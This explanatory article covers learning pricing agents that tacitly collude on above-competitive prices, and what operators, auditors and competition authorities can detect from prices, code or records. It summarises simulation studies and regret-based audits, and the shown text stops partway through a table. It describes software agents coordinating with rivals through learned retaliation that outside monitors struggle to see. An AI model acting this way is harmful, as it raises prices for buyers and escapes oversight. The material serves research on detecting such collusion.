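# What human monitors can detect in learning pricing agents

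## Learning pricing agents, tacit collusion and who is watching

A pricing agent is software that sets a seller's prices. Airlines and hotels have used such software for decades, and online marketplaces have since brought it to small sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of vendors had automated their prices by 2015. Many of these programs follow a fixed rule, such as staying a cent below the cheapest rival. A learning pricing agent starts without a fixed rule and adjusts how it sets prices based on the results it observes. The person who installed it may not know what rule it ends up with.

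In simulations, learning pricing agents often settle on prices above the competitive level, although nobody instructed them to collude and they send one another no messages. This worries the public authorities that enforce competition law, and it raises the question of whether a person monitoring the agents could tell that this was happening. That person might work for the operator, the firm that runs an agent and can see its settings, logs and sales, or for a competition authority, which observes from outside.

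### How the agent learns

According to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a note prepared for the G7, commercial pricing software forecasts demand using data on prices, sales volumes, stock and customers' responsiveness. It then compares how different prices would affect profit or revenue and applies the best one in near real time. Firms rarely disclose more than this, so researchers build their own agents. The one they have studied most uses Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that works by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation.

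The agent goes round a loop. It observes the situation, sets a price, receives a profit and updates its estimates. In the usual set-up the situation, or state, is simply the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. The agent stores its estimates in a table with one row for each state and one column for each price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices there are 225 states, and so 3,375 cells. After each period the agent revises one cell, by this rule:

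$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right]$$

- $Q(s,p)$ is the estimated long-run value of charging price $p$ in state $s$.
- $\pi$ is the profit the agent has just received.
- $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\max_{p'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')$ is the highest value in that row of the table: the agent's current estimate of how well it can do from there on.
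- $\delta$, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes future profit count for less than present profit.
- $\alpha$, the learning rate, is the weight on the new evidence. At 0.15, the cell keeps 85 per cent of its old value.

Suppose that both sellers charged 1.70 last period, that $\alpha$ is 0.15 and $\delta$ is 0.95, and that the agent tries a cut to 1.57. The cell for that move is 5.90. The cut earns a profit of 0.321, but it leads to a state whose best cell is only 5.60, perhaps because the rival has tended to answer cuts with cuts. The bracket comes to 0.321 + 0.95 × 5.60 = 5.641, and the cell falls from 5.90 to about 5.86. If the cell for staying at 1.70 is 6.08, the agent will go on charging 1.70. An operator who opened the table at this point would find several thousand numbers like these, with no cell labelled "punishment" and no instruction to keep prices up.

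To learn, the agent must sometimes charge a price that does not look best. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, it picks a price at random with a probability that starts at one and shrinks steadily, and otherwise picks the price with the highest value in the row. The rule updates only the cell just visited, so the value of a price the agent has rarely tried is unreliable. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that this alone can keep prices high, because with positive probability the agents stop experimenting before they have learned that a price cut would be profitable.

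Learning is also slow. At mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed 850,000 periods on average before their pricing rules stopped changing, although prices started to rise much earlier. At one price a day, that is over two thousand years; at one a minute, it is about nineteen months. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) therefore treats live Q-learning in real markets as impractical, but notes that vendors who supply small online sellers increasingly offer self-learning tools of some kind. Q-learning is therefore best treated as a simple, well-understood stand-in for commercial products whose workings few outsiders have seen.

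Mathematicians have proved that a single Q-learning agent in a stable environment will, under certain conditions, find the best policy. When two agents learn together, each one's environment keeps changing because it includes the other. No general theorem guarantees that they will settle on fixed policies, or which ones, so researchers run simulations to find out what outcome the settings produce.

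### Cartels, tacit collusion and high prices

In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. This was an ordinary cartel in that people made a deal, and an investigator could look for traces of it. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) distinguishes such cases from those in which competitors pass sensitive information through a shared pricing vendor, and from those in which advanced systems, given only the goal of maximising profit, learn to coordinate by themselves.

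That last possibility is a form of tacit collusion, in which sellers sustain high prices through their reactions to one another, without communication or agreement. Economists call the pattern a reward-punishment scheme. A price cut by one seller sets off a period of low prices from the other, after which high prices return, so a seller that takes the whole sequence into account does better by leaving its price alone. Human sellers can do this too, and tacit collusion was a familiar problem long before software, not least because competition law typically holds sellers liable only if they have made an agreement.

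A price is supra-competitive if it is above the competitive price, whatever the cause. The competitive price is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single period (in game theory, the one-period Nash equilibrium). It is usually above cost, because products differ and a seller that charges slightly more than its rival does not lose all its customers. Calvano and colleagues argue that a supra-competitive price does not prove collusion until the reward-punishment scheme that sustains it has been found, because agents that have learned badly can also charge too much.

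### The standard test market

Most of the simulation evidence comes from one small invented market, or close variants of it. Calvano and colleagues introduced it for pricing agents, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes its demand formula as the standard benchmark in this literature. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. Each product has a quality of 2 and costs 1 per unit to make. Buyers choose between the two products and an outside option, which is to buy neither and has a value of 0. Seller 1's share of the buyers is

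$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

and its profit is $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$. Economists call this logit demand. The number 0.25 governs price sensitivity: the smaller it is, the more readily buyers switch when one product becomes dearer. The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for the outside option.

If both sellers charge 1.70, each exponent is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, and $e^{1.2}$ is 3.32. Each seller's share is 3.32/(3.32 + 3.32 + 1) = 0.435, and each earns 0.70 × 0.435 = 0.304.

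To find the competitive price, consider a seller thinking of charging a little more. It gains the increase on every buyer who stays, and it loses the margin on every buyer who leaves for the rival or for the outside option. The two effects balance when

$$p = c + \frac{0.25}{1-q}$$

where $c$ is the unit cost. With a cost of 1 this gives a price of about 1.47. A single owner of both products would not mind buyers moving from one to the other and would count only those who give up on both. Its best price, the monopoly price, is about 1.92.

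| Both sellers charge | Share of each seller | Buyers who buy neither | Profit of each seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.471 | 6% | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.435 | 13% | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 27% | 0.337 | 1 |

The last column is the measure that most studies report. The collusion index places realised profit on a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is joint monopoly profit:

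$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

For a price of 1.70 that is (0.304 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.7.

The index measures profit but is easy to misread as a measure of price. A price of 1.70 lies halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, yet it already yields seven-tenths of the extra profit. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) notes the same thing about the exact midpoint and attributes it to the shape of the profit curve, which rises steeply at first and flattens towards the monopoly price. Above that price, profit falls. If both sellers charged 2.35, they would lose so many buyers that each would earn 0.223, the same as under competition, and the index would be 0. At still higher prices it would be negative. *Who Leads and Who Collects*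 (Lee, 2026) also reports a price-based index because some of the language-model markets it studied drifted above the monopoly price.

The competitive and monopoly benchmarks change with the number of sellers. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, put them at 1.37 and 2.00 with three sellers, and Lee puts them at 1.33 and 2.05 with four. An index of 0.7 therefore corresponds to different prices in different studies.

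In the same example, high prices last only if something deters each seller from undercutting the other. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66. For that period, its profit rises from 0.337 to 0.41, while its rival's drops to 0.20. If the rival then charges the competitive price forever, the cutter gains about 0.07 once and loses about 0.11 in every later period. The cut is therefore unprofitable overall for any seller whose discount factor is above roughly 0.4, which is also the threshold that Calvano and colleagues give for this kind of permanent retaliation. Temporary retaliation also works if it costs the cutter more than the cut brought in.

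### One price, two explanations

An observer without the simulation's full information sees only that two sellers both charge 1.70, period after period. If their unit cost is 1, that price is 15 per cent above the competitive level and the collusion index is 0.7.

But the competitive condition, $p = c + 0.25/(1-q)$, also holds at a price of 1.70 if the cost is different. Each seller's share at that price is 0.435, so the competitive margin is 0.25/0.565 = 0.44, and 1.70 is the competitive price for sellers whose cost is 1.26. Sales figures would not help the observer tell the two cases apart, because buyers respond to prices and not to costs, so the shares are identical. Only the sellers' profits differ, at 0.304 each if the cost is 1 and about 0.19 if it is 1.26.

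The example holds even if the observer is only modestly wrong about cost. In this market, each extra cent of cost raises the competitive price by about nine-tenths of a cent, so an error in estimating cost leads to an almost equally large error in estimating how much of the price is excess. Unit cost is also harder to estimate in a real firm than in a model, because it includes returns, marketplace fees and what the seller could earn by selling the stock later.

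Even someone who knew the cost exactly, as the operator more or less does, would need to know how buyers respond. If the cost stays at 1 while the price sensitivity parameter changes from 0.25 to 0.40 and quality rises to about 2.17, the competitive price is again 1.70 and each seller's share is again 0.435. A margin of 0.70 may therefore reflect loyal customers as easily as weak competition.

The collusive and competitive cases differ in what would happen if a seller changed its price. Where the cost is 1, a seller could cut its price from 1.70 to 1.57 and raise its profit for that period from 0.304 to 0.321, so something must explain why it does not. Where the cost is 1.26, any price change would immediately lose it money, so no further explanation is needed. Two agents that have settled at 1.70 produce the same flat price line in either case. The rival's answer to a cut is an off-path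 response, meaning how an agent would price in a situation that did not occur in the observed data. Eschenbaum and Meylahn explain that a price history records one path through the agent's policy and leaves out how that policy would respond anywhere else. If neither agent cuts its price, the reward-punishment scheme never operates, so no price history, however long, will contain it.

### Who can see what

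Posted prices are the only data open to everyone. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon lets sellers retrieve current and past prices for any product with a simple query, and a journalist or academic can collect prices from public web pages. These outsiders can see that the price stays at 1.70, but little else.

The operator sees the same posted prices for its rivals, along with its own costs, its sales, its agent's settings and a log of every price the agent tried. The simulated agent in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) has much the same view, since it observes its own demand and both firms' prices. Unlike any outsider, the operator can also change its own price on purpose and see what follows. It cannot see its rivals' costs, sales or software. If it rents its own software, it may not fully understand that either. The OECD describes vendors that supply competitors with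 a coordinated pricing tool without telling them about the common strategy.

An authority that has not opened a formal investigation is in a similar position to an outsider. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), auditors without access to the code or data can survey users, scrape web pages, query a platform's public data interface, run programs that pose as customers, or recruit real customers to record what they are shown. The CMA's *Algorithms* (2021) says that such methods can identify potentially problematic systems, but that a regulator needs to audit a system to understand fully how it works and whether it breaks the law.

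An authority with compulsory powers can raid premises, demand documents, code and data, and interview the engineers. In a consumer-protection case against the hotel-comparison site Trivago, data scientists at the Australian authority obtained the source code and read it line by line, but the two sides' experts still disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The OECD also warns that reading the code may not reveal collusion unless someone has written it in, which is consistent with the table of 3,375 unlabelled numbers described above. Eschenbaum and Meylahn suggest a middle course, in which the authority can query a frozen policy, a fixed copy of the agent's pricing rule with learning switched off. The authority could then test how the agent would respond to a price cut that no seller ever made.

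Computing the collusion index exactly requires the true cost and demand, which only the researcher who built the market knows.

| Observer | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider (customer, journalist, academic) | Posted prices, now and over time | Costs, sales, software, responses to price cuts that nobody made |
| Operator | Its own costs, sales, settings and logs; rivals' posted prices; rivals' reactions to its own price changes | Rivals' costs, sales and software; sometimes the inner workings of software it rents |
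| Authority without compulsory powers | Posted prices, survey answers, results of test purchases and simulated customers, whatever firms or informants volunteer | Internal records, code, reliable cost figures |
| Authority with compulsory powers | Documents, code, input and output data, cost and sales records, engineers' testimony; a frozen policy, if it can obtain one and run it | True demand, which it must estimate; the purpose of a learned rule that no person wrote |
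| Simulation researcher | Everything: true costs and demand, every estimate in every agent, and the response to any price cut the researcher cares to force | How closely the simulated agents resemble those that firms use |

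## Simulations in which everything is visible

Researchers disagree about what their pricing agents have learned even in simulated markets, which they built and can observe in full. Collusion should be easier to tell apart from other causes of high prices in these markets than in real ones.

### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning agents into the standard market. Each could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43, a little below the competitive price, to 1.97, a little above the monopoly price. Each could remember the two prices charged in the previous period. The probability of a random price fell from one according to

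$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

where $t$ is the number of periods so far and $\beta$ sets the speed. In the version they analysed most closely, $\beta$ was 0.000004. An agent therefore still picked at random two times in three after 100,000 periods, about one time in seven after 500,000, and less than one time in fifty after a million. Random picks alone visited each of the table's 3,375 cells about 20 times. A session ended once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions.

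The collusion index averaged 0.85. It stayed between about 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, so the result did not depend on one particular combination. The agents ended on the same constant price in 28 per cent of sessions and on different constant prices in 37 per cent. In the rest, prices cycled, mostly over two periods. A monitor who looked only for identical, constant prices would have missed nearly three-quarters of these markets.

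To check whether the agents had merely learned badly, the researchers took away two things collusion needs. Sellers must care about future profit for the threat of retaliation to deter them, and they need memory to retaliate. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. Agents without memory also ended with only modest gains. Some of the remaining gain came from the price grid, which doesn't include the exact competitive price. The nearest grid price above it already yields an index of about 0.12.

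They also varied the market itself:

| Market | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two equal sellers (baseline) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Second seller's cost is half the first's | 0.76 |
| Second seller's cost is a quarter of the first's | 0.71 |
| Demand varies at random (smaller and larger shocks) | 0.80 and 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
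| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

The figures for three and four sellers are high by human standards. In the early laboratory experiments that Calvano and colleagues cite, people often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours, although later experiments are more mixed. The index fell with three sellers partly because the agents had a larger table and explored it less thoroughly. With more exploration, the index for three sellers rose to about 0.75. Unequal costs, which economists usually expect to obstruct collusion, lowered the index only moderately, and the less efficient seller took more than its share of the extra profit. Random entry and exit weakened collusion most, with retaliation becoming mild and a sizeable fraction of price cuts proving profitable.

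### Forcing a price cut

Prices drop when agents lose their patience or memory. This suggests that retaliation was holding prices up, but does not show any retaliation happening. To test for retaliation directly, Calvano and colleagues intervened in sessions that had already settled. The example below uses sessions in which both agents had settled at 1.78, with profits calculated from the market's demand formula.

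1. Both agents charge 1.78, and each earns 0.32 per period.
2. The researchers override one agent for a single period and give it the price that would earn most against 1.78, which is about 1.62. Its profit rises to 0.35. The rival has not seen the cut yet, so it stays at 1.78 and its profit drops to 0.24.
3. The researchers let go, and both agents follow the rules they have learned. The rival cuts its price by about 13 per cent, to 1.54. The first agent does not go straight back to 1.78 either, and prices just above its rival. Each now earns about 0.25.
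4. Prices climb back to where they began, in most cases within five to seven periods.

The cut raised the first agent's profit by 0.03 in one period, then lowered it by 0.07 in the next. On average, a cut reduced the agent's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent, and more than 95 per cent of these cuts lost money. The researchers repeated the exercise with every possible price cut and found that the rival's response depended little on the size of the cut. After a small cut, both prices fell by more than the initial cut. The researchers took this as a sign of punishment, because a system that was only returning to its resting point would not overshoot.

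Outside the laboratory, this evidence is easy to miss because the response lasts only a few periods and would look like an ordinary price war to an outsider who noticed it.

### Agents that take turns

Real sellers seldom change their prices at the same instant. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore simulated two Q-learning agents that took turns setting prices, each seeing only its rival's current price. Their products were identical, so the cheaper seller took every buyer. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs settled on a fixed price that gave both agents more than the competitive profit, and neither could earn more by changing its price. In 241 of those runs, the fixed price was the monopoly price.

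Klein forced a price cut in the 241 monopoly-price runs. The agents undercut each other for several periods, and then the price jumped back to the monopoly level. Because the jump came at different times in different runs, the average across runs shows a smooth recovery, although no individual run recovered that way. Someone who learned from such a graph what retaliation looks like would wrongly expect a gradual recovery when watching a single market.

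With 25 possible prices, the agents rarely settled on a fixed price. Instead, they undercut each other step by step until one of them raised its price sharply and the undercutting began again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, and Klein notes that petrol stations often price this way. In any one run, the same agent always made the costly increase and the other benefited. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark even though almost none of these runs was an equilibrium. Frequent undercutting therefore does not guarantee competitive prices.

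### High prices without punishment

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged contrary evidence from a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, who found that Q-learning agents held back output, which raises prices, and that agents with no memory held back more than agents that could retaliate. In 2022 Asker, Fershtman and Pakes reported large margins among agents that either had no memory or cared only about current profit, so retaliation cannot explain those margins.

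Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accepted those findings and proposed calling high prices "genuine collusion" when a reward-punishment scheme sustains them and "spurious collusion" when they persist because the agents have failed to learn that cutting prices would increase their profit. They attributed the difference largely to how the agents explore.

Their test market was harsher than the standard one. The products were identical, each unit cost 1 to make, and buyers would pay up to 2, so the cheaper seller took the whole market and the competitive price was the lowest one above cost. One group of agents explored at random, as in 2020. The other group started with profit estimates that were too high for every price, a method called optimistic initialisation. Whatever price such an agent tries, it earns less than it estimated, so it lowers that estimate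 and moves on to a price whose estimate it has not yet lowered. It stops searching when its estimates match the profits it has been getting.

Without memory, the randomly exploring agents ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With a finer price grid, they ended up almost exactly at cost. The optimistic agents kept their prices well above cost. Mixing the two methods gave prices in between, and more random exploration led to lower prices.

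An optimistic agent can get stuck at a less profitable price. Suppose it tries 1.50 a few times while its rival is charging 1.30. It sells nothing, so its profit estimate for 1.50 falls sharply. Later both agents settle at 1.80, where each serves half the buyers and earns 0.40. A cut to 1.50 would now win every buyer and earn 0.50, but the agent doesn't try that price again because its estimate is still low.

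The researchers then gave the agents one period of memory. The randomly exploring agents still priced competitively when they were impatient, but they raised their prices as the discount factor rose, and eventually earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit. These patient agents retaliated when the researchers forced a price cut. Optimistic agents that lacked memory or gave almost no weight to future profits did not retaliate, although their prices were also high.

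Banchio and Mantegazza describe another route in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). Their agents have no memory and choose between a high and a low price, and each updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. While both charge the low price, profits are poor and their estimates for it fall until the high price looks better. Because both have had the same poor profits, they tend to switch at about the same time, which makes the high price profitable. Occasional experiments with undercutting eventually make the low price attractive again. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises it as alternating phases of cooperation and defection at moderate rates of exploration. The effect disappears and the agents settle on the low price if each instead updates both estimates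 every period, using what the other price would have earned against the rival's actual price.

Agents can also price too high without taking their rivals into account. Klein reviews work by Hansen, Misra and Pai on agents that favour whichever price still has the highest potential value. When demand contains little noise, two such agents end up testing the same prices at the same time. Neither gets data on what would happen if it alone were cheaper, so neither learns to undercut. An operator could therefore truthfully report that its software ignores competitors' prices, even if the software's own prices were above the competitive level.

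### Why the cause matters when the price is the same

A pair of colluding agents and a pair of badly trained ones can both keep charging 1.80. Their tables may also look alike, since in both the estimate for cutting the price is lower than the estimate for keeping it. For the colluding agents that estimate is low because the rival would retaliate, while for the badly trained ones it is wrong. A monitor can't tell the two apart from the tables alone and has to calculate or test what would happen after a cut.

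The distinction affects how long the high price is likely to last, even though buyers pay the same either way. An operator whose agent is missing an easy profit has a strong incentive to fix it, and a single trial price cut would reveal the gain. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon discard software that failed so badly. If the rival retaliates, the same trial loses money, and the operator learns that the high price is worth keeping.

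The remedies also differ. More random exploration, or updating every estimate at once, lowers prices that are high by mistake, but neither reliably works against retaliation that the agents have learned correctly. Calvano and colleagues report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes still found genuine collusion among agents that updated every estimate at once, in settings where collusion was feasible.

### Doubts about the punishment

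This evidence relies heavily on the forced-cut test, which later work has made look less conclusive. Epivent and Lambin forced one agent to raise its price and found that the rival started the same price war as after a cut. A human cartel would be unlikely to punish a member for charging more. Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that the collusion is still genuine, because some textbook strategies also punish any departure from the agreed price. But they admitted they were puzzled that agents learn this by trial and error.

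Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the standard market and then switched learning off. They first reproduced the original result. When they forced one agent to cut its price, its rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, and the rival lowered its price in 960 pairs, on average to about 1.51.

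They also checked where play leads from each of the 225 possible states. In 914 pairs every state led back to the same resting pattern, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance, and the recovery is not evidence of what set it off. Calvano and colleagues reported nearly the same figure, 92 per cent of sessions, and read it as evidence that the agents reliably resume cooperation. Their point about overshooting does not settle the matter, because in the session they mapped in detail, the route back from almost any state first ran through low prices, and agents that merely followed such a route would overshoot too.

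A one-period price cut of the original kind lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But in their most damaging finding, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best possible sequence of prices against each partner's fixed rule earned 17.5 per cent more on average than not deviating. On this account, retaliation deters the cut that researchers tested but not a more profitable one, and prices stay high because no agent ever tries the more profitable cut.

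That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which made a similar calculation and found that in about half the sessions neither agent could gain by changing its rule, and that agents lost only 0.2 per cent on average by not changing it. In the 2026 population, at least one agent could gain in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. Differences in training may explain some of the difference in results. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after a fixed two million periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited for the pricing rules to stabilise. Until someone reconciles the two results, a price war after a cut is good evidence that a rival reacts, but weaker evidence that this reaction keeps prices up.

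Other researchers still interpret the response as real punishment. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the rules that Q-learning agents converge on as an implicit penal code, and proposes to detect and dismantle it. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) uses a stricter test, in a simulated financial market where two agents must each sell off a holding of shares. The researchers force one agent to deviate with the same first trade in two runs. In one run the other agent responds as it has learned to, and in the second it carries on as if there had been no deviation. The difference in the deviating agent's costs between the two runs is the effect of the response alone. In this market the other agent responded by selling faster, which depressed the price while the deviating agent still had shares to sell. The test needs a simulator that can run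 the same moment twice.

### Newer learning methods

Q-learning with a table is old and slow, and commercial developers have better methods. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so that experience with one price also informs the estimates for similar prices. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action much as Q-learning does, but learns from random batches of past experience. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the pricing rule directly, in small steps.

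Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the three methods, running each one 20 times against a copy of itself in three markets. The average collusion indices were roughly these:

| Market | Q-learning table | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard market (similar products) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
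| Identical products | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

In the standard market, the newer methods came close to competing. Deng and colleagues suggest that shuffled experience and gradual updates keep the agents from settling on a high price, although they did not test that explanation separately. In the last row, a capacity limit moved PPO from the bottom of the scale to about a third of the way up, so a method that competes in the standard market may not do so everywhere.

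They also matched a trained Q-learning agent, with its learning switched off, against a newcomer using DQN or PPO. The Q-learning agent kept its price at around 1.75 to 1.80, while the newcomer settled near 1.60. The newcomer's profit index was mostly above 1, so it earned more than its share of the monopoly profit, and the Q-learning agent's was near 0. Any retaliation the Q-learning agent had learned did not stop the newcomer from undercutting it indefinitely. This result fits the findings of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso better than the conclusion of Calvano and colleagues that trained agents leave very little room for exploitation.

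Most experiments also give both sellers the same settings, though competing firms would have no obvious reason to share settings unless they bought from the same vendor. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that agents with different settings have difficulty reaching an outcome in which they all earn supra-competitive profits. Agents that also learned to model their rivals' behaviour overcame this difficulty.

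Results from a more realistic market are less reassuring. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, modelled goods such as airline seats, which sellers hold in fixed numbers and must sell by a deadline. Each selling season lasted 20 periods. In theory, collusion should break down. Nobody can punish a price cut made in the last period, so sellers should compete then. That removes the threat that would have kept prices up in the period before, and so on back to the start.

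The agents did not follow that reasoning all the way. Prices first fell to the competitive level while both agents were experimenting heavily, then rose together over many seasons. The collusion index reached 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN, although PPO had been the more competitive of the two in Deng and colleagues' standard market. The trained DQN agents raised their prices during each season and undercut each other only near the end. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that regulators could watch for the gradual joint rise, which is visible in posted prices, but rising costs would produce a similar pattern. The fixed stock also raises the competitive price in this market from 1.47 to 1.69, and an outsider unaware of it would mistake most of that difference for pricing above the competitive level.

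Friedrich and colleagues conclude that rewards and punishments keep prices up, but when they forced one seller to cut its price, the rival reacted only slightly. Over the season, the seller that made the cut broke even, and its rival lost 0.2 per cent of its profit.

In *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) use this case among others to argue that researchers have been too quick to call high prices collusion. Of the nine studies they tabulate, six forced a deviation and three found clear punishment. All three used Q-learning tables, and one was Epivent and Lambin's, in which the agents also punished price rises. For deep methods, Pai and colleagues think unstable or incomplete learning is a more likely explanation for high prices. They propose that researchers should claim collusion only if they show that deviating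 gives a seller a lower discounted profit than not deviating.

A newer paper, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), partly meets that standard. It used soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning method that learns a pricing rule and an estimate of its value together and can choose any price within a range. These agents could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, or six years at one price an hour, compared with roughly a million periods for Q-learning. In 36 per cent of simulations, the agents had learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found such deviations too lenient a test for Q-learning.

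Where punishment did not support the high prices, Frick found that profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. Those prices are spurious by the usual definition, and an operator ought to want to correct them. But the ordinary variation in a real firm's sales would hide a gain that small, so an operator that tried a cut would see no benefit and have little reason to keep the lower price.

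## Statistical tests on a seller's price and sales records

An authority may be able to obtain a seller's records, though it cannot force a price cut in a live market as a researcher can in a simulation. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that needs only those records. The auditor checks whether the seller's prices were close to the most profitable ones, given what its rivals were charging at the time. A seller that meets this standard is competing, whatever its rivals do, so any firm can choose to comply on its own. The auditor does not have to read the agent's code, which would reveal little if the agent is a neural network, or run the agent on invented market conditions, which might leave out those under which it colludes.

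### Calibrated regret

The audit measures calibrated regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one. Computer scientists also call it swap regret. Averaged over $T$ periods, it is

$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\right], \qquad u_t(p) = (p-c)\,x_t(p)$$

- $p_t$ is the price the seller charged in period $t$, and $c$ is its unit cost.
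- $x_t(p)$ is the quantity it would have sold in that period at price $p$, so $u_t(p)$ is the profit it would have made.
- $\sigma$ is a replacement rule, which gives a substitute for every price the seller used. One such rule changes 1.70 to 1.57 wherever it occurs and leaves 1.60 alone. The maximum is over all possible rules.

The formula uses rivals' actual prices in each period, so it leaves out retaliation. A colluding seller may be right that a price cut would start a price war, but its calibrated regret is still high because the cut would have been profitable if rivals had not reacted. Hartline, Long and Zhang intend this, since they regard a price as collusive if it makes sense only because of how rivals would respond later. An agent that has merely failed to discover a profitable cut also has high regret, so the measure does not distinguish this spurious collusion from the genuine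 kind.

A weaker and more common measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with what a single fixed price would have earned throughout. For this measure, $\sigma$ in the formula must give the same substitute for every price. The difference matters when a seller has information about demand. Hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher, and that is not collusion. If a hotel charges 100 on weekdays and 80 at weekends, calibrated regret tests separately whether 100 and 80 were each the right price, so the auditor doesn't need to know why the hotel uses two prices.

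Hartline and colleagues give an example in which a colluding seller passes the weaker test. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuation of each product is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Seller 2 always charges the collusive price of 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30, which is its best price for that group, and charges everyone else 0.66. Working through the demand gives these profits:

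| Seller 1's prices | Its profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for the rest (actual) | 0.178 |
| The best single price for everyone, about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.60 for the rest | 0.191 |

No single price would have earned the seller more than the prices it charged, so its best-in-hindsight regret is not positive. The seller earns enough from its information about low-value buyers that this test misses its collusion on everyone else. Calibrated regret detects the collusion, because the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 and leaving its price of 0.30 unchanged.

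Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that, even without private information, a seller can sometimes steer a rival into supra-competitive prices if the rival's algorithm belongs to a common family that minimises only best-in-hindsight regret. Both sellers earn more than they would in competition, and both pass the weaker test. This could not happen if both had low calibrated regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues have shown that it can still happen if only one does. In that case, the seller doing the steering has high calibrated regret and would fail an audit. An authority therefore has to audit every significant seller in a market, because prices may not be competitive even if one seller passes.

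The audit also cannot treat matching price movements as suspicious, because honest sellers all respond to the same changes in demand. But some coordination is visible only in how sellers' prices move together, and *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that audits of one seller's records can miss it.

### Two sellers at 1.70

Suppose both sellers in the standard market charge 1.70 in every period and an auditor examines one of them. That seller's prices and sales are the same whether its unit cost is 1 or 1.26, but its calibrated regret is different. If its cost is 1, lowering its price to about 1.57 would raise its profit from 0.304 to 0.321, so its regret is 0.017 a period. If its cost is 1.26, no other price would earn more, so its regret is zero.

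An auditor seldom knows the exact cost. Hartline, Long and Zhang therefore let the auditor set a range of possible costs and use whichever cost in that range gives the seller the lowest regret. They call a seller that passes on this basis "plausibly" non-collusive. For a seller charging 1.70, the result depends heavily on the range:

| Assumed unit cost | Most profitable price against a rival at 1.70 | Calibrated regret per period |
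|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.017 |
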